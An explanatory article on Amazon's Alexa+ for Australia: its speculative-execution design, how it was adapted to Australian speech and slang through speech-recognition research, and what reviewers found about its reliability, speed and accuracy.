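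In **speculative execution**, a small, fast model picks an expert or API while a slower, more accurate model processes the same request. The system starts on the fast model's choice immediately, so the work is already under way if the slower model makes the same choice. Otherwise, the system discards that work and starts again.

Here is an illustrative example with invented times. The fast model takes 0.2 seconds, the accurate model takes 1 second, and the API call takes 0.8 seconds. Without the guess, the user waits for the accurate model and then the API, which is 1.8 seconds. With a correct guess, the API call finishes just as the accurate model confirms it, after 1 second. A wrong guess still takes 1.8 seconds. If the guess is right with probability *p*, the average delay is:

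*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1.8 = 1.8 − 0.8*p* seconds

A guess that is right half the time cuts the average time to 1.4 seconds, and one that is right 80% of the time cuts it to 1.16 seconds. Even a guess that is always right can't bring it below 1 second, because the system still waits for the accurate model.

Speculation uses more computing power, since two models work on each request. It can also do harm if the system acts on a wrong guess. The system can safely check whether a restaurant has a table, because it can ignore the answer, but booking the table could leave someone with a reservation they never wanted. Tran said the team had to limit speculation to calls that are safe to make or undo.

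### Why do small errors matter so much?

Each step in a request depends on the ones before it, so errors build up. In another illustrative example, the system has to choose the right expert, choose the right API, fill in the details and complete the call. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the whole request works about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so almost one request in five fails.

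For the whole request to succeed 95% of the time, each of the four steps would have to work about 98.7% of the time. Using fewer steps also helps. Two steps that each work 95% of the time will both work about 90% of the time, so the API redesign may have improved accuracy as well as speed.

In practice, one misheard word can cause errors in several steps at once, but a good clarifying question can let the user fix them. If Alexa+ hears "Sunday" instead of "Saturday" but then asks, "Shall I book Sunday at seven?", the user can correct it. The question adds a few seconds, but that is worth it to avoid the wrong booking.

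### How predictable should it be?

An LLM can give different answers to the same words, which is welcome in conversation but not when someone asks for the lights to be turned on. Tran said that playing the right music on the right speaker "most of the time" wasn't good enough.

Alexa+ became more robotic as the team made it faster and more consistent, so they deliberately allowed more variation in conversation. "Turn on the lights" should always do the same thing, but "I'm bored" might lead to music, a joke or a return to an earlier chat about holidays. Tran called this balance incredibly challenging, but didn't say how the team measured success.

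### What changed in 2026?

The basic design seems to have stayed the same, but Amazon added another way for outside companies to connect. In July it announced support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026). MCP is an open standard that lets AI systems use tools from other companies. A business that has already set up MCP for another assistant should need less work to support Alexa+. That could eventually bring more booking services to Australia, though Amazon has not announced any Australian partner that uses MCP.

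Hardware may also matter more. Futurum Group's *Amazon’s Alexa+ Challenges GPT and Gemini with Voice-First Design* argued that splitting AI work between devices and the cloud was still at an early stage, and that Alexa+ worked best on the newest devices.

A future version of Alexa+ may be able to complete several linked tasks from one request. *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (Bonggolto, 2026) summarised a Business Insider report on leaked plans for Moonraker, an unreleased project that would add this ability. Amazon was testing Moonraker with more advanced Anthropic models. The Next Web's *Amazon’s secret ‘Moonraker’ project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race* gave the example "book me a ride and text my friend".

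That is odd, because Amazon had already said in February 2025 that Alexa+ could book lunch and text a friend about it. If Alexa+ did this reliably, Amazon would have less reason to spend more than $100 million on computer chips for Moonraker in 2026, the estimate in the leaked plans. Alexa+ probably handles combinations of tasks its developers prepared for and struggles with unexpected ones. They probably prepared for booking a table and adding it to a calendar, since Amazon chose that for the demonstration in Tokyo. Someone who also wants a taxi and a message to the other three guests would probably do better to ask for one thing at a time.

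## How was it adapted to Australian speech and culture?

To adapt Alexa+ to Australia, Amazon had to make it recognise Australian accents, understand local words and references, and reply in a voice and manner that people like. These are separate problems. For example, a system could transcribe "not bad" correctly and still miss that an Australian who says it usually means "good".

Most of the examples from Amazon and its staff concern words and references. The table sorts the main ones.

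| Example | Meaning | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Arvo", "snags", "servo", "bottlo" | Afternoon, sausages, petrol station, bottle shop | Local words |
| "Not bad" | Good | Local words |
| "How ya going?" | How are you? | Local words |
| The Roosters never play the Magpies | The teams play different football codes | Local references |
| Taking turns to "shout" coffees | Each person buys a round | Local references |
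| Consoling a fan who is "devo" | Devastated, after their team loses | Voice and manner |
| Dry humour | Joking with a straight face | Voice and manner |

Understanding slang also depends on understanding the accent, which none of these examples covers. Alexa+ has to recognise the spoken word "servo" before it can interpret it as a petrol station.

### Local words and references

In 2021, Amazon added more than 100 Australian words and phrases to the original Alexa, the trade site Voicebot reported in *Alexa Can Now Speaks Like an AI From Down Under* (2021). Users could say "flick it on" for the lights, "bucket down" for a weather check or "sparrows fart" for an early alarm, according to Ausdroid.

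An LLM doesn't need a list like that. Its training text probably included most of this slang, and it can use the rest of the sentence to interpret an ambiguous word. "Snag" can mean a problem or a sausage, but in "put the snags on the barbecue" it almost certainly means a sausage.

An LLM may lack an Australian point of view. Blake Nussey, a senior technical product manager for Alexa, said that training sometimes leaves LLMs acting and reasoning like Americans, according to the AAP report in Michael West Media. That is plausible, since so much of the English text online is American. A model with American habits might correctly describe a flat white but still suggest a summer barbecue in July, when it is winter in Australia.

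Nussey said stereotypically Australian things became a metric in the training. A metric is a score that developers use to compare versions of a model or to decide which answers to reward. AAP did not report how this metric worked. Nussey's example was the difference between a latte and a flat white, which suggests a test of knowledge. Developers could ask questions about Australia and keep the version that got the most right. They may also have scored how Australian the replies sounded, which is harder to defend because Australians don't all talk alike.

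Amazon did some of the work outside Australia. In its launch statement, it calls the local team "central" and credits engineers, linguists and speech scientists with fine-tuning the models (training them further on selected examples). Nussey, who is from Brisbane but works in Seattle, credited Amazon's engineers and scientists as well as the Sydney team. Amazon has not disclosed how many people took part or what Australian data they used.

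The football example shows how hard it is to get local knowledge right. Amazon says the Roosters would never play the Magpies, because the Sydney Roosters play rugby league and Collingwood's Magpies play Australian rules. But the Roosters played another Sydney rugby league club, the Western Suburbs Magpies, for most of the twentieth century. Which Magpies someone means can depend on their age and where they live.

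### How do researchers count recognition errors?

The standard measure is word error rate (WER), which compares the system's transcript with a correct one. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025), an American study of automatic speech recognition (ASR), gives the usual formula:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

*S* is the number of substituted words, *D* the number of deleted words, *I* the number of inserted words, and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript.

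If someone says "meet me at the servo this arvo" and the system transcribes it as "meet me at the server this arvo", it gets one word out of seven wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 1/7, or about 14%. Transcribing "the servo" as "a servo" would also give a WER of 14%, but a friend who got that message would still know to go to the petrol station.

A low error rate can therefore hide a serious mistake. If "server" were the only error in a 50-word message, the WER would be just 2%, but the friend wouldn't know where to go. The LLM might correct the mistake, since a server is an odd place to meet. Context helps less when the wrong word also makes sense, such as the name of a different contact.

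### What are Amazon's three methods?

Amazon says its team invented new techniques for understanding speech, "such as reinforcement learning, accent-neutral speech representations, and regional embeddings", but it has not explained how Alexa+ uses any of them. The explanations below draw on published speech research, most of it Amazon's own, and each link to Alexa+ is an inference.

The methods are not unique to Australia. Amazon lists the same three in the Japan section of its international page and says they help Alexa+ understand "global customers". It also gives local examples from other countries there, such as "cuppa" in Britain and the French argument over whether a pastry is a *pain au chocolat* or a *chocolatine*. Amazon probably uses the same methods everywhere and changes the data. Its researchers had already published versions of two of the basic ideas in 2020 and 2022.

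**Reinforcement learning** trains a model by scoring its attempts and making the better ones more likely. In speech recognition, the inputs are recordings and correct transcripts. Amazon researchers describe one version in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The model produces several transcripts of the same recording, and each one gets a score, which can simply be its WER with a minus sign. The training then compares each score with the rest of the group:

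advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model transcribes the servo sentence four times. One transcript has no errors, two have one error each, and one has two errors. The transcript with no errors gets an advantage of about +1.4, so training makes it more likely. The two with one error get 0, and the one with two errors gets about −1.4, so training makes it less likely. Over many recordings, the model could learn to prefer "servo" to "server" when the sound and the sentence support it.

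This only works if the attempts get different scores. *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains that when every transcript of a recording gets the same score, the model learns nothing from it, however difficult the recording is. If all four attempts contained "server" and no other mistake, there would be no better attempt to reward. Amazon would first need to give the model enough ordinary training on Australian speech to get "servo" right some of the time.

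The largest relative reduction in WER that Shivakumar and colleagues reported, 18.4%, was for German. On English recordings from the same collection, the WER of the larger of their two models rose slightly, from 7.5% to 7.7%. The gains were much bigger on unfamiliar recordings of meetings made with a distant microphone, where the smaller model's WER fell from 88% to 38%, mainly because it stopped inserting words that nobody had said. That improvement is encouraging for people speaking from across a kitchen, but the results provide little evidence about accents because none of the test sets focused on Australian speech.

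**Accent-neutral speech representations** are meant to be similar for the same word, whoever says it. A representation is the set of numbers that a neural network computes from a sound. *REDAT* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on recognisers developed at Alexa, using recordings with transcripts and accent labels. One part of the network used the representation to predict the words, while another used it to predict the accent. Training adjusted the representation to make the words easy to predict and the accent hard. Ideally, "servo" would then produce similar numbers for speakers from Brisbane and Boston.

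The training data contained 23,000 hours of American, British and Indian English. The researchers also tested the models on Australian English, which they had left out of the training. They published relative error rates, where 1.00 is the simplest model's error rate for native speakers of American English.

| Method | Native American speakers | Australian speech |
|---|---|---|
| All accents mixed together | 1.00 | 1.39 |
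| Accent label as an extra input | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| Accent-neutral representation | 0.99 | 1.37 |
| Accent-neutral, with accents regrouped by sound | 0.97 | 1.36 |

The best accent-neutral model made about 2% fewer errors on Australian speech than the simplest model, which still left the Australian error rate about 40% above the American one. Amazon has had Australian customers since 2018, so it should now have local recordings to train on, and Alexa+ may do much better.

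**Regional embeddings** work in almost the opposite way, by giving the system information about where the speaker comes from. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, in this case probably a region. The system receives it along with the sound and learns to adjust for the region's pronunciation, and it might also learn which words and place names to expect. "Region" could mean Queensland, but it could also mean all of Australia, since Amazon uses the same phrase for other countries.

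The closest published Amazon work is *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The study identified 431 American ZIP codes where Alexa's speech recognition did badly and gave the model a label showing whether a speaker came from one of them. Without the label, the word error rate in those areas was 56.3% higher than elsewhere. With it, the gap fell to 38.5%, but errors elsewhere rose by 1.6% in relative terms. If the error rate elsewhere was 10% without the label, for example, adding the label would have raised it to about 10.2% and cut the rate in the badly served areas from 15.6% to about 14.1%.

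Location is only a rough guide to accent. When Dheram and colleagues sorted the training recordings from those ZIP codes by sound, only 40% had the speech characteristics they associated with the group. Australian postcodes would have the same weakness, because neighbours can have grown up in different states or countries. A wrong label can also do harm. In the 2020 study, the models with accent labels did worst on Australian speech because they had no Australian label and had to treat Australians as speakers from somewhere else.

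Adapting a model to one region can make it worse for others. In *Reducing Geographic Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition via Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Trinh, Ghahremani and colleagues (2022) limited how much adaptation could change the parts of an Alexa model that mattered most to users overall. This cut errors by a relative 3.2% in the worst-served region and a relative 1.3% overall.

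A system could still combine accent-neutral representations with regional embeddings, for example by ignoring accent when it identifies sounds and using the region when it chooses between similar words. Amazon has not said whether Alexa+ does this.

### How well do speech recognisers understand Australians?

The independent studies below show which speakers are likely to have trouble with Alexa+, but not how much, because none of them tested it. Amazon has not published an error rate for Australian users.

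Mainstream Australian English seems to cause few problems for a good speech recogniser. In *Application of ASR to a sociolinguistic corpus of Australian English*, Weiss, Gnevsheva and colleagues (2024) tested Microsoft's Azure service on 20 urban and regional speakers. The error rate was low overall, and neither region nor gender affected it, although some characteristically Australian vowels could still cause mistakes. Local adaptation does help. Szalay (2022) found that Google's American and Australian recognisers were each significantly more accurate on their own dialect.

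*PAREDA* (Jin, Srirag and Joshi, 2026), a newer study from the University of New South Wales, gives error rates for three accents. It uses recordings of people discussing research papers about language technology, and tests OpenAI's Whisper, Microsoft's Phi-4 and CrisperWhisper, a recogniser designed to transcribe casual speech word for word.

| Speech | Whisper | Phi-4 | CrisperWhisper |
|---|---|---|---|
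| Australian | 18.2% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| Indian | 9.6% | 9.0% | 4.1% |
| Northern Chinese | 15.0% | 8.6% | 4.4% |
| Australian, played 1.5 times faster | 26.0% | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Australian, with added noise | 22.5% | 14.1% | 10.9% |

The study had only one speaker for each accent, so these figures can't show that Australian accents are harder to transcribe than Indian ones. The Australian may have mumbled more. CrisperWhisper may also have had an advantage, since the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting its output. The evidence on speed and noise is more convincing, because all three systems did worse on the Australian's recordings when the researchers sped them up or added noise. People often talk to smart speakers quickly and in noisy rooms.

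Rare words were another weakness. Jin and colleagues found that a very small version of Whisper had an average error rate of 45.8% for technical terms and 7.6% for common grammatical words. "Bottlo" is probably rare in training data from outside Australia, though it isn't a technical term.

Further training on similar speech reduced the errors. The WER of a medium-sized version of Whisper rose from 13.5% to 15.8% after training on a large collection of mixed accents, then fell to 4.5% after training on the study's own recordings. The final figure understates the errors to expect with other speakers, because the same three people supplied the training and test recordings. Still, the result suggests that recordings of Australians asking for music and timers would improve Amazon's speech recognition more than a general collection of accents would.

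Evidence on other migrant accents is thin. Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, collected recordings from 57 speakers because existing test sets barely covered Nepali-accented English. They describe a sharp drop in accuracy for under-represented non-native accents in general. Many Nepalis live in Australia, but this was not an Australian study.

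The clearest sign of a problem comes from speakers of Aboriginal English. Around 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak it, or about 3% of Australians, according to *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025). Speakers may drop or add an "h", say "aks" for "ask", or use words from ancestral languages, such as "dardy", Nyungar for "good". Some varieties are close to mainstream Australian English, while others are mostly unintelligible to people who speak only the mainstream kind.

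*‘We gotta act white’* (2025), by the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro, describes researchers' interviews with speakers about voice-operated devices. Amy, 25, asked a device to call one of her sisters, and it started calling an old boss. Others said they put on a "customer service voice" to make the technology work, even at home. Some blamed themselves and wondered whether they were slow learners. The article doesn't give the number of interviewees, name the devices or report error rates, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is or whether Alexa does better than its rivals.

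WER is also a poor measure for Aboriginal English, which has no standard spelling. It counts "Black" as an error if the reference transcript has "Blak", and "Cadigal" as an error for "Gadigal", even though communities use both spellings. A system can also replace a local name with an unrelated word. Autocorrect once changed "Boorloo", the Nyungar name for Perth, to "Barolo", an Italian wine, as Rodriguez Louro (2026) recounts in *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias*. That was typed text, but a speech recogniser can make the same kind of mistake with an unfamiliar name.

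Google is working on the problem with the University of Western Australia by building a collection of Aboriginal English recordings (Hutchinson, 2025, *A partnership with The University of Western Australia to improve speech technology*). Hutchinson and colleagues expect the recordings to be openly available if the project's Indigenous advisory committee agrees. Amazon might then be able to use them too. Neither Amazon's launch statement nor its Australian guide mentions Aboriginal English.

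### Does one Australian personality suit everyone?

Kate Gooden, Alexa's country manager, told AAP that the assistant was "truly and authentically Australian" and that Australian culture was "all about slang and dry humour". According to Amazon's guide, Alexa+'s local knowledge includes the iconic status of the sitcom *Kath & Kim* and the need for a "democracy sausage", the kind sold outside polling places, on election day. *A New Era Of Efficiency* (Mayor, 2026), an article the website Boss Hunting produced in partnership with Alexa, describes the intended personality as respectful, humorous and distinctly Australian.

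The obvious objection is that this describes only some Australians. Even within one city, people speak differently. The *Sydney Speaks corpus* contains recordings of 265 Sydneysiders of different ages, social classes, genders and ethnicities, collected to study how Australian English varies and changes. Tastes may differ too. A retired farmer in Queensland and a student newly arrived from Nepal may both want the weather forecast but may not enjoy the same jokes.

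Giving Alexa+ some local character is still reasonable, because it could otherwise default to American habits, which would represent Australians even less well. Many of the references are also widely shared. For example, voting is compulsory, so most adult citizens have had the chance to buy a democracy sausage, whatever their background.

It also matters whether Alexa+ uses slang or only understands it. Its ability to understand "arvo" doesn't affect someone who says "afternoon", but if it replies in slang, everyone in the room hears it, including people who find it forced or don't understand it. Amazon would do best to make Alexa+ understand as many kinds of Australian English as possible and use slang sparingly in its replies. A training metric based on stereotypes could lead it to use more slang if the metric rewarded replies for sounding Australian.

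Amazon says that "Australia's diversity is unique" and that its teams are "committed to getting it right". It describes that diversity as ranging "from state rivalries to regional slang and local places, people and events", but does not mention migrants or Indigenous Australians, the groups for whom speech recognition is most likely to fail. Amazon also says that Alexa+ learns people's preferences and adjusts its tone. That could help if it learns to drop the slang for people who don't like it, but Amazon has not published evidence that it does.

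Britain had a similar debate over the British personality Amazon gave Alexa+ there, and some users may prefer the old, no-nonsense version, according to Eastern Eye's *Alexa gets a British personality as Amazon rolls out AI upgrade*. One solution is to let people choose a style, and Amazon has introduced three, called Brief, Chill and Sweet, according to TechRadar's *'I’m radiating pure joy and ready to make your day incredibly amazing'*. Brief would suit Australians who want the forecast without banter, but neither of Amazon's Australian pages mentions these styles.

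## How well does it work?

Most people who have used Alexa+ day to day find it better at conversation than the original Alexa but less reliable with some simple commands. The evidence comes mainly from the United States, where reviewers have used it since mid-2025. In Australia, most published accounts describe demonstrations that Amazon staged.

### What have Australians found?

Amazon planned more than 30 live demonstrations for its Sydney launch, according to Michele Butti, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa outside the United States. Butti spoke to Long (2026) in *Sonos woes, USB vs TV drama and Alexa+ Launches in Australia*, an episode of the EFTM podcast. Butti and two colleagues presented the demonstration that AAP covered, according to a photo caption in Michael West Media. Alexa+ got the email, the personal details and the song title right. This shows that Alexa+ can do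 these things when Amazon picks the requests, but not how often it fails in people's homes.

EFTM was less impressed on launch day, reporting that Alexa+ had been "rather slow to respond" in early demonstrations. The Tom's Guide reporter was still "a little sceptical" after an afternoon of demonstrations, though less about whether the assistant works than about whether to let it plan the day and run the home. The reporter promised an update after a few weeks with an Echo Show 8, but Tom's Guide does not appear to have published one. CHOICE, Australia's best-known consumer testing group, does not appear to have tested the assistant either.

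In a Boss Hunting article, Mayor praises Alexa+ for keeping up when people interrupt themselves or change their minds. Boss Hunting produced the article in partnership with Alexa, so it isn't independent evidence, though longer tests abroad support some of the praise.

The most useful Australian account comes from Long, who used Alexa+ in an office for about two weeks. Long had two Routines on the original Alexa. "Alexa, I'm here" turned on the lights and televisions, and "Alexa, I'm leaving" turned them off. Alexa+ treated both phrases as conversation. It welcomed Long on arrival and wished Long a nice day on departure, but left the lights as they were. To turn on the lights and televisions, Long had to say "Alexa, run the routine I'm here". Long also struggled to demonstrate features that seemed like truly advanced AI.

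This is one person's experience in one office, and a change of settings might fix the fault. But Long travelled to London in June as a guest of Amazon Australia and had no obvious reason to be harsh. The fault could also affect many other people, because Butti said Australian customers each run more than 40 Routines a month on average. A trigger phrase that nobody would say in conversation, such as "office on", might be safer, though Long didn't mention trying one.

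### Longer tests in other countries

Reviewers in the United States were the first to use Alexa+ for weeks. TechRadar's *I've spent a week with Alexa+ early access* is a daily diary. Del Rey's *Is a ‘pretty good’ Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* (2025) described a few weeks of use for Fortune. A New York Times review followed, reprinted as The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025). Siegler's *Grading Alexa+ on a Curve* quotes at length from a Verge review based on months of use. Tom's Guide's *I’ve been using Alexa+ for 3 months* covers use in a family home.

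British and European reviews appeared in 2026, including T3's *I’ve been using Alexa+ for two weeks* and Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?*. The American technology writer David Pogue was the only reviewer who kept a score, in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. WIRED tested Alexa+ in a kitchen for a month and judged that the test went badly, according to *Amazon's Alexa+ Stumbles After a Month of Real-World Kitchen Testing*.

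| Review | When | Device | Length of use | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | June 2025 | Large Echo Show | One week | Promising but unfinished |
| Del Rey | July 2025 | 8-inch Echo Show | A few weeks | "Pretty good" |
| New York Times, in The Star | August 2025 | Echo Show 8 | Not stated | Went back to the original |
| The Verge, in Siegler | About September 2025 | Not stated | A few months | Smarter, but not smart enough |
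| Consumer Reports | From October 2025 | Echo Show 15, 1st generation | Several weeks | Much better, and kept it |
| Tom's Guide | 2025 | Echo Show 21 | Three months | Worth trying on a newer Echo Show |
| T3 | About April 2026 | Newer Echo Show | Two weeks | Impressive, sometimes annoying |
| Notebookcheck | June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | A big step forward, with new faults |
| Pogue | About July 2026 | 11-inch Echo Show, lent by Amazon | A filmed session and later retries | About half of 135 tasks right |

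The reviewers asked for different things on different devices, so the table can't show whether Alexa+ improved over time. Most of them used a device with a screen, which makes mistakes easier to notice, so someone using an Echo Dot without a screen might miss a few.

### Conversation and memory

Reviewers agree most that Alexa+ is good at conversation. The T3 reviewer struggled to find a question it couldn't answer, having asked whether sweet peas planted too early would grow leggy and how to cheer up a Tottenham fan before the club's relegation. Alexa+ can also follow several instructions at once. The New York Times reviewer set three kitchen timers with one sentence.

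Some of the best results were with small children. The original Alexa regularly had trouble with the "ums", pauses and repeated words of a five-year-old in the Consumer Reports household, but Alexa+ understood the child almost every time. The Tom's Guide reviewer said the same of a four-year-old with a speech delay. Both families are American, and Alexa+ may make other errors with Australian accents.

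Alexa+ is worse at detecting when a user has finished speaking. Del Rey had to say "Alexa" again several times after normal pauses in conversation. The TechRadar diarist needed at least four attempts to dictate a frequent flyer number because the assistant kept interrupting.

Follow-Up Mode, which Amazon turns on by default, keeps the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer. Notebookcheck's reviewer set a timer while cooking and went back to talking with family. Some minutes later the timer was gone, apparently because Alexa+ had heard part of their conversation and treated it as a request to cancel.

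If Alexa+ listens for longer, slow speakers have time to finish, but it also picks up more of other people's talk, so Amazon can't solve both problems just by changing that time. Households that mostly give single commands may be better off turning Follow-Up Mode off.

Alexa+'s memory was good but not dependable. When Tom's Guide tried it, the assistant correctly recalled the time and date of a parent-teacher meeting. For Consumer Reports, Wroclawski uploaded a photo of an apple pie recipe, and the assistant repeated the exact quantities. Two weeks later, it could not identify the recipe Wroclawski meant and found it only after more prompting.

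### Smart home control and music

Alexa+ makes setting up a smart home much easier. When Wroclawski said the bathroom was damp, it turned on the exhaust fan. It also needed only one spoken request to create a Routine that switches on the backyard lights when a camera detects movement at night. The TechRadar diarist's security light had been dimming itself to 5% and turning amber for years. Alexa+ suggested two Routines that kept it bright and white.

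Alexa+ is less reliable at running the devices day to day. The original Alexa handled the command "Turn on the bathroom fan for 15 minutes" for The Verge's reviewer. Alexa+ sometimes replied that it had to create a Routine, which then didn't run, and at other times turned the fan on and never turned it off. The reviewer tried about a dozen times without a consistent result, according to the passage Siegler quotes. Pogue could ask for the temperature in a room but couldn't change it, and the Alexa app listed a Sonos speaker as a light.

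The New York Times reviewer asked Alexa+ to cancel a morning alarm, as the original Alexa had done hundreds of times, but it did nothing. Small failure rates matter for requests like this because a command that works 99% of the time still fails three or four times a year for someone who uses it daily, and people remember those failures. Futurism quoted Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, a smart home reviewer at The Verge, as saying that LLMs "aren't designed to be predictable".

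Music caused similar trouble. When Del Rey requested music without naming the Echo in front of them, Alexa+ said Spotify was playing, but the room was silent. Pogue asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five" and got two other jazz recordings, then 23 seconds of silence. After hours of work, Pogue found that Alexa+ was treating the Spotify account as a free one, which can't play songs on request. Removing and re-adding the account fixed the problem.

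Alexa+ played the wrong track and, worse, kept announcing that "Take Five" was playing without ever mentioning the account. It also said it had made a playlist of Broadway opening numbers on Spotify, although that feature works only with Amazon Music. An accurate error message would have saved hours. Butti told Long that people use Alexa for music even more than for smart home control, so Australians who link Spotify should test a few specific songs first.

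### Calendars, bookings and shopping

Calendar requests were among those Alexa+ handled most reliably. Pogue found that asking about Monday's appointments or moving a board meeting worked flawlessly, and Wroclawski had no trouble adding an event for the first and third Tuesdays of every month. The TechRadar diary from June 2025 records one lapse, when Alexa+ accepted two appointments for the same time without detecting the conflict.

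Restaurant booking matters most for Australia because it is the only outside service on Amazon's Australian list that Alexa+ can arrange. Alexa+ found a local Italian restaurant for Consumer Reports and reserved a table, and the New York Times reviewer also liked the booking feature. Del Rey wanted a new sushi restaurant that didn't use OpenTable, and got only its phone number. Two successes are too few to estimate how often bookings go wrong, but the limited choice of restaurants seems to be a bigger problem than failed bookings.

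Other services gave mixed results. Ordering an Uber by voice worked for Del Rey and Pogue. But Alexa+ got Wroclawski's home address and destination wrong, then recited the correct home address when asked. It offered Pogue a Thai restaurant on either Grubhub or Uber Eats and kept asking which to use, even after Pogue repeatedly said "Grubhub".

Australians can also shop on Amazon through Alexa+, but reviewers' experiences suggest caution. Alexa+ told Pogue that a MacBook Neo started at $639 while the screen showed $696. When asked for presents for a son turning 21 who likes video games and football, it displayed gifts for women. The New York Times reviewer asked for the box grater recommended by Wirecutter, a product review site, and noticed before ordering that Alexa+ had named the wrong one. Amazon says the Australian version asks customers to confirm before it places an order, but this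 only helps if they know exactly what they are ordering.

### Are its answers true?

Alexa+ answers far more questions than its predecessor, but some of its answers are false. In Notebookcheck's test, it said that Lake Neufeld in Austria was only a few metres deep. The lake is 24 metres deep, which the reviewer knew only because people go diving there. Alexa+ had probably confused it with Lake Neusiedl, which is shallow. When the reviewer asked again in the phone app to get a screenshot of the mistake, Alexa+ answered correctly every time.

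Alexa+ gave Wroclawski the wrong day for a snowstorm. It wrongly told Pogue that Ryan Gosling had been in *Mamma Mia*. When Pogue asked where to find past requests, it described buttons that don't exist in Amazon's app. But it also gave Pogue a useful train time and the correct number of cases in a current disease outbreak.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original Alexa answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 2 wrong, while Alexa+ answers 98 and gets 8 wrong. Alexa+ gives 90 right answers instead of 58, but four times as many wrong ones. The extra right answers are worth the extra errors for a family arguing about trivia, but not for someone asking whether two medicines are safe together, because "I don't know" would have led them to ask a pharmacist.

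### How long does it take to respond?

Amazon's Daniel Rausch recalled in The Star that an early internal version took more than 30 seconds to play a song. By about September 2025, The Verge's reviewer was waiting up to 15 seconds for some requests and more than 10 for the weather or a song. Lights and thermostats responded fast enough, and the reviewer attributed this to local connections between the devices.

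Later reports describe shorter waits. In June 2026, Notebookcheck found that even simple instructions took a few seconds on older devices, which was noticeably longer than before. None of the reviewers published timed measurements, so all of these customer figures are impressions or estimates. Still, the drop from more than ten seconds to a few is large enough that Alexa+ probably did get faster, for the reasons Amazon's engineers have described. EFTM's remark about slow demonstrations in Sydney suggests that people still notice the delay.

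Amazon says its newest Echo devices are faster, and commenters on the Notebookcheck review agreed. Anyone with an older Echo can try Alexa+ on it before buying a new one.

### Is it pleasant to talk to?

The T3 reviewer found Alexa+ long-winded and too enthusiastic first thing in the morning, but telling it to give shorter answers and calm down in the mornings helped. It had been much worse in development. Rausch told the New York Times reviewer that a request for a ten-minute timer could then produce a 500-word essay on the history of kitchen timers.

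Some faults in how Alexa+ speaks are just funny. It read the dashes in a moussaka recipe as minus signs, so it listed "minus 500 grams of potatoes" for Notebookcheck's reviewer. Other faults wore people down. Del Rey spent several minutes asking it to speak more slowly, but each request had the opposite effect. When Del Rey doubted its advice about Spotify, it replied, in effect, that this was Del Rey's problem.

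Reviewers are more divided over Alexa+'s jokes and compliments. Alexa+ made a dad joke about the TechRadar diarist's eye appointment, and the diarist thought it was badly timed. Tom's Guide quotes a reviewer whose partner sarcastically asked for "mediocre recipes", to which Alexa+ replied by offering the beige wallpaper of the food world. They laughed, but the reviewer found the exchange increasingly unsettling. Another Tom's Guide reviewer thought it was sweet that the assistant praised their daughter's crochet.

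### Does it really fail half the time?

Pogue's result, about half of 135 tasks, is the most striking number in any of the reviews and the easiest to misread, because the tasks weren't a random sample of what people ask. Pogue took many of them from Amazon's list of more than 50 things to try, which features new abilities that few people ask for every day, such as making a podcast or writing a song. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about eight percentage points, therefore doesn't apply.

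Some of the failures shared a cause. One wrong account setting could spoil every request for a specific song, and Alexa+ repeatedly failed to recognise subscriptions Pogue already had. A household without those two problems would have got a better score.

How often Alexa+ succeeds depends heavily on the mix of requests. Suppose, as an invented example, that it gets 98% of simple commands right and 60% of ambitious ones. It would then succeed about 94% of the time in a household where nine requests in ten are simple, but 79% of the time for a reviewer who tried equal numbers of each. Amazon could therefore be right that most customers have a better experience than Pogue did, even if Pogue is right about the advertised features.

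Amazon told Pogue that his account did not reflect most customers' experience and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs. Its statement did not include a success rate to compare with Pogue's. Amazon also chose the list of things to try, so it is fair to expect them to work.

### Which faults has Amazon fixed?

Reviewers sometimes returned to a problem, or tried something that had defeated someone else months earlier. The table gives the clearest cases.

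| Fault | Earlier report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Motorised curtain not recognised | Consumer Reports, October 2025 | Worked some weeks later |
| Uploaded documents and images | Failed at first for Consumer Reports | Worked later, though recall was patchy |
| No way to change the tone | TechRadar, June 2025 | T3 changed it by asking, 2026 |
| Takeaway order refused | Tom's Guide, 2025 | Possible for Pogue in 2026, with the Grubhub loop |
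| Waits of more than ten seconds | The Verge, about September 2025 | A few seconds for Notebookcheck, June 2026 |
| Trouble with Spotify | Del Rey, July 2025 | Trouble again for Pogue, about July 2026 |

Missing features have tended to arrive, and waits seem to have shortened. Errors in everyday requests have been more persistent. Two reviewers who tried Spotify a year apart both had trouble with it, though perhaps for different reasons.

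Amazon updated Alexa+ again two weeks before the Australian launch. Wilmot (2026), in *Alexa+ just got a major free update*, reported wider smart home abilities, more outside services and new payment options. The update may not have fixed existing features, and Long's Routines failed the following month.

### What do Amazon's own figures show?

Amazon reported that Alexa+ users in the US had twice as many conversations and made three times as many purchases. Those figures date from early 2026, when Alexa+ had tens of millions of users. Amazon also reported five times as many recipe requests, but it didn't say what it was comparing any of these figures with.

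The missing baseline matters because the first people to get a new product are often the keenest. For example, two customers of the original Alexa might talk to it ten times a day, while eight others talk to it twice a day. If only the two keen customers got Alexa+ and their behaviour didn't change, Alexa+ users would still average five times as many conversations as everyone else.

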